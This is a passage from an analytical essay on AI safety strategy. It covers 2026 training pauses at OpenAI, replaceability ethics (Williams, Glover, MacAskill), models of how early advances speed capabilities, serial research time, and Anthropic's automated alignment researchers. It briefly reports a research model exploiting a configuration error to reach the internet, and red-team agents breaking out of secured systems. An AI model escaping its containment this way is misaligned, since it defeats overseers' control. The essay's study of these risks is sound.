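In 2026 some employees did speak out, though not always as whistleblowers. The Anthropic researcher resigned. In October, three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI denied this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they disputed. They also warned that the firings were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking, KJZZ reports.

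This episode offers evidence for both sides. Employees investigated a serious failure from the inside and then criticised the company in public, which Ellen had doubted they would do. But if their account is true, a company can punish the staff whose independence was supposed to justify working there. Even if OpenAI's account is true, employees who saw three colleagues dismissed may share less with outsiders.

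### Slowing down together

The July hack also led to restraint on a much larger scale. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the change would affect later ones.

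OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The company could also choose which work to restart first and gave priority to safety and alignment research, whereas a researcher who withdraws can stop only her own work.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its secured systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some of the agents reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause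 over security concerns*. METR and Redwood had found separate weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on leading models. It said the company was still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on. A firm that stops training can set such a condition for starting again, but a researcher who quietly declines a project can't, because the project can go on without her agreement.

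The pauses were too short to show much about how far a company would go. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that the August pause was ordinary self-interest, since no company wants to train models that break out of their containers and expose it to lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought OpenAI had earlier been less careful than even its own interests required. Self-interest may be enough to make a company fix failures that hurt it, but it protects less well against risks that fall mainly on other people, or that the company could reduce only by giving up its lead over rivals.

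A 25-day halt at one company also would not necessarily delay dangerous AI by 25 days, because OpenAI's other research continued in August and competitors could use any halt to catch up. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of leading AI companies, tried to address this problem. It said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

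The letter didn't ask anyone to stop work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures and that the signatories disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

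The list of signatories supports what *I Would Have Solved Alignment* said about credibility. It included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If everyone worried about AI had refused to work in the industry, these companies would have had different leaders, who might not have signed. But the companies might also have built less capable systems, so the letter doesn't prove that joining was the right choice.

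*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the proposal. When Pachocki explained the August pause, he said he had signed because companies and countries urgently needed ways to coordinate. In September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the release of more powerful systems, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Altman then promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. These companies' commitments didn't bind a competitor that preferred to go faster.

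Refusals could have more force if people made them together. A company can replace one safety researcher, but it would struggle to replace hundreds of engineers and its chief scientist if they all refused to continue a training run until outsiders had checked the safeguards. That would be much closer to a company pause than to one person's withdrawal. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were numerous and senior enough to attempt such a refusal at some companies, but the letter committed them only to a request.

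## Does it matter if someone else would have done the work anyway?

If somebody else would do the same work within six months, as Krueger thought likely, a researcher who withholds a method delays both its harm and its benefit by six months at most, so her work may matter less than she hopes.

Debates about careers often use this kind of reasoning. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who might have saved nine. In that case, her taking the job saves one additional life a week. She is highly replaceable, meaning someone else would soon have produced nearly the same result.

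Somebody will fill the charity's one post whoever applies, but a researcher can make a discovery happen sooner. If a researcher finds the honesty method in March and a rival would have found it in July, people can use the method and start building on it four months earlier.

### Comparing two histories

A researcher can estimate her own contribution in four steps:

1. Name the result. "Learning from human judgements" had several independent inventors before ChatGPT, but "a general assistant trained on human rankings" had hardly any. Someone who wants to feel harmless will be tempted by the broad description.
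2. Estimate who else would produce it, and when. Useful evidence includes rival groups working on the same problem, the money a solution would earn, and any tools or models that a rival would still need.
3. Compare the history in which she does the work with the history in which she doesn't, up to the point at which AI becomes dangerous. The difference between them is her effect.
4. Discount the safety benefit in the same way as the harm. If a rival would have supplied the method in July, she can claim credit only for the safety gained by having it since March.

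The second step needs a range of dates because a single best guess can mislead. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival would find the honesty method in 4 months, a 30% chance that it would take 12 months, and a 20% chance that nobody would find it before dangerous systems arrive in five years. Her average lead is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 60, or 17.6 months. This is more than four times the most likely figure, and about two thirds of it comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would find the method in time.

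Even in past cases, people often dispute when someone else would have done the work. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and this delay slowed progress drastically. A critic replied that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. The critic also thought that people at the big laboratories had discussed it many times, so the delay had almost no effect. A long gap between discovery and wide use may mean that rivals are slow, or only that the idea wasn't very useful yet.

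The same essay warns researchers not to assume that something obvious to them is obvious to everyone. It argues that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and that they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT. Christiano was more confident that others would pick up useful ideas. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), the post that started his debate with Habryka, he argued that if people had failed to adopt RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder alternatives worked just as well, rather than that nobody had tried. If weak market pressure did make others slow to find useful ideas, they should be faster now, because ChatGPT brought so much money and competition, and RLHF would be a poor guide to how long a useful idea goes unfound today.

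The third step is also complicated because one replacement sets off others, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. If Sophie takes the charity job, the runner-up takes some other job, which displaces a third person, and so on. One shortcut is to assume that the chain ends with someone just good enough to enter the field.

With research, the important question is what the rival does with the time it saves. If the rival would have spent four months on the honesty method, the researcher frees that time by publishing, and the rival might use it to solve another safety problem or to make the next model more capable. Either effect could be as large as the four-month lead, and estimates of spillover usually leave out both.

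### The same discount on the benefit

During the debate over RLHF, a critic argued to Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had roughly no effect, good or bad, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves of the critic's argument. He said that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has mainly this kind of effect. By the critic's logic, nobody who scales up language models affects the arrival of general AI, because somebody would have scaled them up eventually. And even if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to compare its harm with its benefit.

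The critic was right to ask for consistency, though. A researcher can't assume that rivals were only months behind when she estimates the harm her work did, then assume they were years behind when she estimates the good. Habryka recalled that people who defended RLHF to him had also argued that their work made a real difference and might well not have happened without them.

The two discounts can still differ, because the harm and the benefit may come from different features of the same work. Law firms will pay for a model that makes fewer false statements, so rivals have a strong reason to find even a crude way to achieve this. Fewer customers will pay to know whether a model hides its goals from its developer. Suppose rivals would take four months to match the honesty method's commercial value but three years to match its value for detecting deception. By publishing, the researcher brings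 the extra sales forward by four months and gives safety researchers a three-year head start.

The safety benefit of a paper can also be more replaceable than its spillover into capabilities. For example, a safety team may publish an explanation of how a model works when three other teams are about to publish the same one. The paper may also contain an observation that nobody else would have made and that leads to a better model design.

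Another participant in the debate, who admitted to not having thought about it much, suggested that safety researchers should leave RLHF to capabilities researchers, who needed it for their products anyway, and work on the problems RLHF wouldn't solve. This works well when safety researchers can start on those problems before the commercial method exists. Christiano argued for RLHF partly because he thought they couldn't, since they needed a working version to study its failures.

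### Does an early gain grow over time?

In response to Conjecture's compounding argument, Shah replied that under exponential growth, an early gain brings every later level of capability forward by the same amount of time. The result can change if rivals would have made the same gain later, or if growth isn't exponential.

He measures a gain by how long the field would have taken to make it anyway. This works whenever growth depends only on the current level of capabilities C, so that dC/dt = f(C) for some function f. A discovery that raises C by a fraction e, from C₀ to C₀(1 + e), then makes the danger point arrive earlier by exactly the time the field would have taken to make that gain.

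If dC/dt = kC and capabilities double every 120 days, a 1% jump saves 120 × log₂(1.01), or about 1.7 days.

This assumes that nobody else would have made the improvement before AI became dangerous. Suppose instead that a rival would have made the same 1% improvement 180 days later. The field is then 1.7 days ahead of where it would have been, but only for those 180 days. After that, it is at the level it would have reached anyway, and since growth depends only on that level, later progress is the same too. The early discovery therefore makes a difference only if AI becomes dangerous during those 180 days.

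The essay's defenders offered a counterexample. If a discovery draws an extra $2 billion into AI and that money grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years. A later discovery gives the money less time to grow. Shah asked why they measured the discovery in dollars, and why it should be worth the same amount no matter when somebody makes it.

The answer to his second question makes a real difference to the result. In the example with a rival, suppose the discovery adds a fixed amount to C, not a fixed percentage, and that this amount is 1% of C on the earlier date. Capabilities have grown 2.8-fold by the time the rival makes the discovery, so the same amount raises them by only about 0.35%. The early discovery then has a lasting effect of 1.1 days. Most training improvements probably behave more like percentages, because a trick that saves 1% of the computation does so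 whether the budget is small or large.

A commenter suggested that compounding might matter more if growth were faster than exponential. The simplest equation for such growth is dC/dt = kC². The percentage growth rate is kC, which rises with capabilities, as it might if AI systems did more and more of the research. The solution is 1/C = 1/C₀ − kt, so 1/C falls by k every day until it reaches zero and C becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, but the equation may describe growth up to the danger point reasonably well.

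Suppose again that the researcher makes a gain of fraction e, and that a rival would have made it L days later. On the rival's date, the two histories have these values of 1/C:

- With the early gain, 1/C is 1/[C₀(1 + e)] − kL.
- With the later gain, 1/C is (1/C₀ − kL)/(1 + e).

With the early gain, 1/C is lower by kL·e/(1 + e). Since 1/C falls by k a day, the field is L·e/(1 + e) days ahead, and it stays ahead. If the gain (e) is 1% and comes 180 days early (L), the field is about 1.8 days ahead. This is roughly 1% of 180 days, because being 1% more capable makes the field's percentage growth 1% faster over that period.

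If nobody else would have made the gain, it shortens the time left before C becomes infinite by a fraction e/(1 + e). A 1% gain saves about 11 days if three years remain, and 36 days if ten years remain. Under this equation, the essay is right that early advances are more dangerous, but Shah's method still gives the correct answer because the field is slower early on and would have needed longer to make the same gain.

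The table compares these cases for a 1% gain. In the exponential cases, capabilities double every 120 days.

| How capabilities grow | When others would have made the gain | How much sooner danger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| dC/dt = kC | Not before the danger point | 1.7 days |
| dC/dt = kC | 180 days later, same percentage | 0 days |
| dC/dt = kC | 180 days later, same fixed amount | 1.1 days |
| dC/dt = kC², three years before C becomes infinite | Not before the danger point | 11 days |
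| dC/dt = kC² | 180 days later, same percentage | 1.8 days |

### What the equations leave out

These results no longer hold if an advance attracts investment that raises the growth rate itself. Suppose it attracts enough money to make capabilities grow 1% faster, and a rival's product would have attracted the same money 180 days later. Even with ordinary exponential growth, the field ends up permanently 1.8 days ahead of where it would have been, whereas a technical gain that a rival would have made anyway had no lasting effect.

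The effect is much larger if the new money makes growth more than 1% faster, or if no rival would have attracted that money for years. The estimates for ChatGPT, which ranged from one to sixteen weeks, were mostly about money and competition. A researcher who wants to limit the harm from her work may therefore achieve more by avoiding a spectacular demonstration than by hiding a small improvement.

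Christiano expected other influences to work in the opposite direction. He found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI only half a year closer. Building chip factories, raising budgets and training researchers all take time, and more impressive models speed them up only partly. Progress would therefore slow after an early advance while these caught up.

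A contributor from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, reported some evidence against a slowdown of this kind. The group compared two models of technological progress. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so an early breakthrough hardly changes what happens later. In the other, advances arrive at random and accumulate, so a large one makes every later level of technology arrive sooner. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress. This fits the second model better, because a return to the trend would have meant slower growth afterward. The work was unpublished and used a small, probably incomplete data set without rigorous statistics. The contributor still guessed that Christiano was right.

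A discovery could also change which kind of AI people build. The essay's defenders thought the industry's move towards ever-larger general language models was partly a historical accident, set off by GPT-2 and GPT-3. They could imagine a field that had settled on smaller, specialised systems, which they thought would have been safer. If they are right, some advances have effects that can't be measured in days. This is a much more serious criticism of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained deliberately, than of the side effects of safety research. Christiano also noted that the Transformer came from ordinary language researchers at Google, and that the idea of training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment.

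### How much safety researchers add in total

Christiano's guess of less than 1% for all careless safety work rests on a comparison with deliberate capabilities work. He thought that if the field grew by a tenth, with all the newcomers working on capabilities, progress would speed up by only about 3%, because many researchers pursue the same ideas and much of the progress comes from computing power. The same number of safety researchers should speed up progress less, because they aren't trying to.

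In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he guessed that careless safety researchers advance capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. A tenth of 3% is a 0.3% speedup, which over ten years would bring dangerous AI about 11 days closer.

The weakest part of the calculation is Christiano's guess that a safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as someone working on them full time. He believed that most of the safety community would put the figure nearer 100%, and that many would say ten times for good alignment work. At ten times, ten safety researchers would advance capabilities as much as a hundred full-time capabilities researchers. He considered this the most substantive disagreement but offered no measurement to settle it. Even if he is right, an average of 0.3% could come from a few projects with large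 effects and hundreds with none.

Christiano's calculation doesn't subtract what other people would have discovered anyway, and doing so would lower the figure further. But the calculation also leaves out most of the effect of publicity, which could raise the figure.

### George and the chemical weapons factory

People also use replaceability as a moral excuse, and philosophers have argued about it for decades. In a 1973 example by Bernard Williams, which MacAskill retells, a chemical weapons factory offers George a job. He strongly opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone else will take the job and do it with far more zeal, so the factory will produce more of them.

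If results are all that matter, George should accept. Williams argued that George has a strong reason to refuse, because the work goes against his deepest commitments. This reason concerns his integrity and doesn't depend on how many weapons the factory makes.

George resembles a safety-minded engineer who could take a capabilities job that would otherwise go to an enthusiast. The researcher with the honesty method differs from George because her work does some good in itself. She may also be committed to avoiding work that improves AI only because it could lead to a catastrophe. If so, and if the method would make a catastrophe less likely, she acts on her commitment by releasing it.

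MacAskill makes a similar point about climate campaigners. He grants that Williams is right about George, but considers someone who opposes oil companies because they harm the environment. If she could do more for the environment by working for one and giving away most of her salary, he thinks she would be wrong to see the job as a betrayal of her principles. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research and printing.

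MacAskill also considers the people such work harms. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company that would otherwise have hired somebody else. Her decision needn't add any carbon dioxide to the air, and her donations help people. If it doesn't, her decision leaves nobody worse off. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

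This defence is weaker for a discovery than for a job that a rival would have filled. If a researcher publishes the honesty method four months early and the extra sales bring dangerous AI closer, some people are worse off than if she had waited. She needs MacAskill's other defence, which covers harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend, and which requires a benefit well above the harm. He thinks it would be wrong to save 101 people if doing so caused 100 deaths, even as a side effect.

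### Glover's answer to the excuse

Jonathan Glover gave a more searching reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He starts with a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research and says, correctly, that somebody else would do it if he didn't. Glover notes that a hired killer or a torturer could say the same.

Glover takes the view that consequences decide what is right, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse. His answer is that the scientist has counted too few consequences:

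- If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research. The person who takes the weapons job instead might not have done anything useful.
- Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins it. A refusal on principle could slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he could campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.
- He may plan to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. Glover thinks that constant pretence of this kind is hard to confine to one part of a person's life.

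The other research a person could do instead seems the most relevant consideration for AI safety. If companies are going to make their models more honest anyway for commercial reasons, a researcher who does that work gives up the chance to work on something they would neglect. This is a reason for her to change topic even if her work wouldn't advance capabilities at all.

Glover admits that these considerations won't always be enough. He thinks it may be right for the scientist to accept the job if he is obscure, has a large family to support and has no hope of finding another. Glover is also impatient with people who refuse mainly because they want to keep their hands clean. He recalls Dostoevsky's story of an angel who tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

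A safety researcher who withdraws only so that she won't be the one to cause harm is open to the same criticism, because other people may be worse off as a result. Glover allows that her character may be admirable. He thinks people confuse whether someone has acted rightly with whether that person deserves admiration, and that a good trait can sometimes lead to a bad decision.

### When many people reason the same way

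Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. Such cases make judging each person's action only by its own effects look inadequate. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* applies the same worry to the small accelerations that alignment researchers cause.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. They begin to feel guilty before the next raid, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean. The bandits no longer feel guilty, but they get just as much food as before, and the villagers go hungry again.

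Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice isn't zero. If a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of it. In his example, 100 bandits each take one of the 100 beans in each of 100 villagers' lunches, so each bandit has taken the equivalent of one lunch. Similarly, if 100 safety papers each bring dangerous AI an hour closer, together they bring it closer by about four days, and each accounts for one hour. The counterfactual method gives the same answer, as long as the hour isn't rounded down to zero.

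The question is harder when people would replace one another. Suppose ten companies all have the honesty method, and everyone can copy it once any of them releases it. Each expects another to release it within a week, so each calculates that its own release makes the method available only a week sooner. These estimates add up to ten weeks at most, but the companies' combined choice could make a difference of three years, because outsiders might need that long to discover the method if all ten held back.

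No company has made a mistake, given what it expects the others to do. Holding back alone would gain only a week, so to improve the outcome, a company would have to change what the others do, which takes an agreement or at least a credible promise.

The obvious objection is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover finds this question less helpful than it sounds, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on his essay, uses lying as an example. We could imagine everyone lying, everyone lying to protect their privacy, or everyone lying to prevent a murder. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a full description must include whatever affects the consequences. For the weapons scientist, that includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job. Asking what would happen if everyone did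 the same then gives the same answer as asking about his act alone.

Glover puts more hope in what he calls spirals. One person's choice affects how many others do the same, their choices affect still more people, and an act that seemed to make no difference can end up making a large one. He thinks nobody can predict how many people it takes to start a spiral or how fast it will grow. A famous researcher could start one by publicly refusing to release a method, but quietly leaving a draft unpublished can't start one because nobody else knows about it.

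People may also excuse themselves too easily when they share the blame. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, criticizes MacAskill's advice to take a controversial job and give the money away. It argues that someone can feel wholly responsible for the good she does with her salary but only partly responsible for the harm her industry does. It cites a man who claims more than three decades on Wall Street and who thought everyone in mortgage securitization would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. By analogy, a researcher who takes full credit for a safety result should not blame its spillover into capabilities on the AI industry.

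Glover considers the possibility that his view would do harm if people believed it, because most would use it to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He accepts that a consequentialist might then have to keep parts of it secret.

The career advisers at 80,000 Hours used to tell readers that their direct impact in a job was typically near zero once they accounted for whoever would have taken it instead. They also used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), they wrote that people had misused the idea and given it too much weight. They admitted that they had been slow to correct this, and thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

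## How much is extra time worth to safety?

If a safety paper brings dangerous AI a month closer, the harm depends on how people would have used that month. Losing it matters little if safety researchers would have spent it waiting for better models, but could be catastrophic if they needed it to finish making that AI safe.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the general case for buying time in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thinks a huge effort could easily be worth it even if it delayed AI by only a couple of years. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might become alarmed and demand further delay. She adds that each year gives the world eight billion more person-years, so people need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. But very few people work on AI risk, and extra time may not help their kind of work.

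### Soares's serial-time argument

Some safety researchers defend work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares thinks most such work does more harm than good because it uses up serial time, the calendar time needed for research steps that must be done in order and can't be sped up by adding people.

He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

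- 900 person-years consist of five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. For example, 180 people could finish them in five years. So could 1,800 people in ten years, even if only a tenth of them did the job correctly, and only half the time.
- The other 100 person-years form four blocks of 25 years each. The blocks can run side by side, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

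If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI two years closer. That leaves 24 years, which is too short to finish any of the four blocks, so the project has made success impossible.

Soares's rule of thumb is that observing how existing models behave is parallel work, since many people can do it at once, while working out the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is more serial. He argues that scientific fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows the subject well enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, many talented newcomers couldn't complete them in the final five years.

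He is more favourable to theoretical research on how agents and optimisation work, even though it might advance capabilities. That research is more serial, and mainstream researchers are less likely to rush to use it. But he still wants theorists to be careful about publishing, because an unusual idea could shorten timelines a lot if nobody else was about to find it.

### How much depends on the numbers

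The toy model has a sharp cutoff, so losing one year does no harm but losing a second is fatal. If dangerous AI were 40 years away, losing both years wouldn't matter, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would fail even if no time were lost.

Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so a loss of time is best measured by how much it lowers the chance of success. Suppose safety research needs 25 years, and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 16 and 36 years from now. The chance of having enough time is 55%. If a project brings every possible arrival date forward by two years, the chance falls to 45%.

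The parallel work must also succeed. Suppose the project raises the chance of finishing that work from 60% to 80%, and that these chances don't depend on when AI arrives. The overall chance of success then rises from 33% (0.55 × 0.6) to 36% (0.45 × 0.8), so the project is worth doing. If the project raises the chance of finishing the parallel work only to 70%, the overall chance falls to 31.5%, and Soares is right to oppose it.

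Two years is also far more time than most safety projects could take away. Christiano's guesses imply that all careless safety research together would bring dangerous AI about 11 days closer over ten years. In this example, that would lower the chance of having enough serial time by about 0.15 percentage points. Soares's argument therefore works best against people who deliberately advance capabilities to help alignment, and he mentions researchers at the leading AI companies who justify their work this way.

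His assumption that alignment contains long serial steps is harder to test. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which took years of concentrated thought. They show that some problems require long serial work, but alignment may not be one of them. On the other hand, the toy model stops when researchers find a solution, and one reader pointed out that other companies and countries would still need time to adopt it.

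### Which work belongs early

The philosopher Toby Ord considers serial work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), a short essay on when to do different kinds of work. He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less people know about it. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that companies build another kind, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

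He then gives four reasons to do some work early:

- Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the right direction. The earlier people correct a mistake, the less they waste.
- Self-improvement includes education, better organisation and political influence, which people can use for longer if they acquire them sooner.
- Growth means raising money or recruiting others. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
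- Serial depth is his term for a long sequence of stages, as when builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew needed a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25 years.

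His advice assumed that there was plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If dangerous AI is now only a few years away, the same reasoning favours direct research, because the threat is easier to see and new recruits have less time to become useful. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work, and work on risks that might come early, because they don't know when they will have to face each risk.

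### Which month goes missing?

Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only those systems will deceive people or cheat on tasks in the ways that matter most. If he is right, the harm from a spillover depends on whether it shortens that late period or only the time before it. Suppose the most useful safety work happens in the last three years before AI becomes dangerous, and a small technical improvement today brings that whole period forward by a month. Researchers lose a month with today's weaker models but still get three years with the advanced ones. But if the improvement attracts enough money to make all later progress 10% faster, the three years shrink to about 2.7, a loss of more than three months.

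Extra time is worth more if safety research improves with the passage of time rather than with better models. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by 25% a year for ten years. The final year then supplies 22% of all their work, and the first year 3%. If dangerous AI arrives a year early, the field loses the final year, when it would have had the most researchers. Soares's serial blocks also depend on time, since a theorist who needs 25 years needs them whatever models exist.

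When safety work spills over into capabilities, theorists can lose a month they need while experimenters lose almost nothing. Someone who thinks alignment mainly needs new concepts should therefore worry more about small accelerations than someone who thinks it mainly needs experiments on advanced models.

### Does slowing down now mean a bigger jump later?

Christiano's view that late work matters most is also part of his argument about overhangs. He thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they discovered their mistake.

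Christiano applies the same reasoning to spending. He would much prefer that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company already spending $10 billion on a training run would need $100 billion to make the next one ten times larger, which few investors could provide. A company spending $1 billion could make the same tenfold increase far more easily. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

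Grace lists related arguments for going fast. Smooth progress makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, and people make better decisions when they know what AI can do. If something else, such as the money available for hardware, limits progress in the long run, going faster now may mean going slower later. The world would then spend more time with informative models without reaching the dangerous ones any sooner. She finds all of this plausible but knows of no decisive analysis, and thinks each argument could go either way.

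*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Getting more out of an existing model advances AI, and future developers will build on the result. The essay adds that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. A technique that is harmless in GPT-3 might be dangerous in a stronger model, and if people discover it early, developers will be able to use it with every later model from the start.

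Rohin Shah didn't see how this answered Christiano, who already accepted that removing an overhang means advancing capabilities. Christiano's claim was that such an advance has a benefit as well as a downside. That's right, but the essay's point still matters for how large the downside is. The benefit is that people are less surprised later, and the downside is that they have less time.

A commenter in the same discussion described a case in which advancing capabilities has no downside. In this case, dangerous AI is certain to arrive in ten years, and pressing a button produces five years of progress immediately, followed by five years with none. After that, progress continues as before. Dangerous AI still arrives on the same date, but safety researchers get five years to study much better models. At the other extreme, if closing an overhang is the only step left before dangerous AI, closing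 it brings the danger immediately.

The commenter thought that closing an overhang is clearly good only if several conditions hold:

- Somebody will almost certainly close it anyway.
- The demonstration doesn't persuade anyone to spend more on AI.
- Having the capability sooner doesn't help people discover the next one.
- Something other than the overhang still prevents dangerous AI.

Real cases rarely meet all of these conditions. ChatGPT showed the public what language models could already do, which is the benefit Christiano describes, but it also attracted billions of dollars in investment. A quieter release to safety researchers and government evaluators would have lost some of the public benefit but avoided much of that investment.

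These conditions are stricter than necessary, since an action can be worthwhile without being clearly good, but they help identify the downsides. The honesty method probably meets the first condition, because customers want honest models, and it is unlikely to remove the last obstacle to dangerous AI. It may fail other conditions, because it could attract more spending and more reliable models could speed up further research.

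The overhang argument also depends on what slows down. If researchers withhold better methods while companies keep buying chips, the unused potential grows. It grows less if the slowdown also limits chip production.

### When AI systems do the research

Everything so far assumes that humans do the safety research. If AI systems can do much of it, far more may get done in a year than now, but the same systems can also speed up capabilities research.

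In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems help build still better ones. In the other, AI systems that people can safely use help make the next ones safe, assess their dangers, and slow development when necessary. He fears that if the first loop runs on fast AI labour while alignment still depends on human labour, which is slow and scarce, there won't be enough time to make AI safe unless the world holds capabilities back.

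Soares's numbers show why the relative speeds matter. Suppose automation starts today and speeds up both capabilities research and the serial safety work by constant amounts:

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of serial safety work | Years until dangerous AI | Years the safety work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26 | 25 |
| 10 times | None | 2.6 | 25 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.6 | 5 |
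| 10 times | 10 times | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 10 times | 5.2 | 2.5 |

In the third case, safety research is five times as fast as before and still fails. In the last two cases it succeeds, but each calendar month is worth ten months of today's research, so losing a month late in the process would be very harmful.

A tenfold speed-up of serial work may also be too optimistic. If half of the 25 years is thinking, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is experiments that nobody can shorten, the work still takes 13.75 years.

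### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well AI systems can do one kind of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattering the user, seeking power and hiding uncertainty.

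For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper, and submit the code to a monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program tested the result and posted the score for all five agents to see. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the small model to copy a stronger one.

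The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model scored 0.4 on a test before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 50%, of the gap. Each behaviour had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean to make it hard to succeed by improving on one test alone. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would get 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that failed to improve on one of the tests would get zero.

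According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the winning methods also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations.

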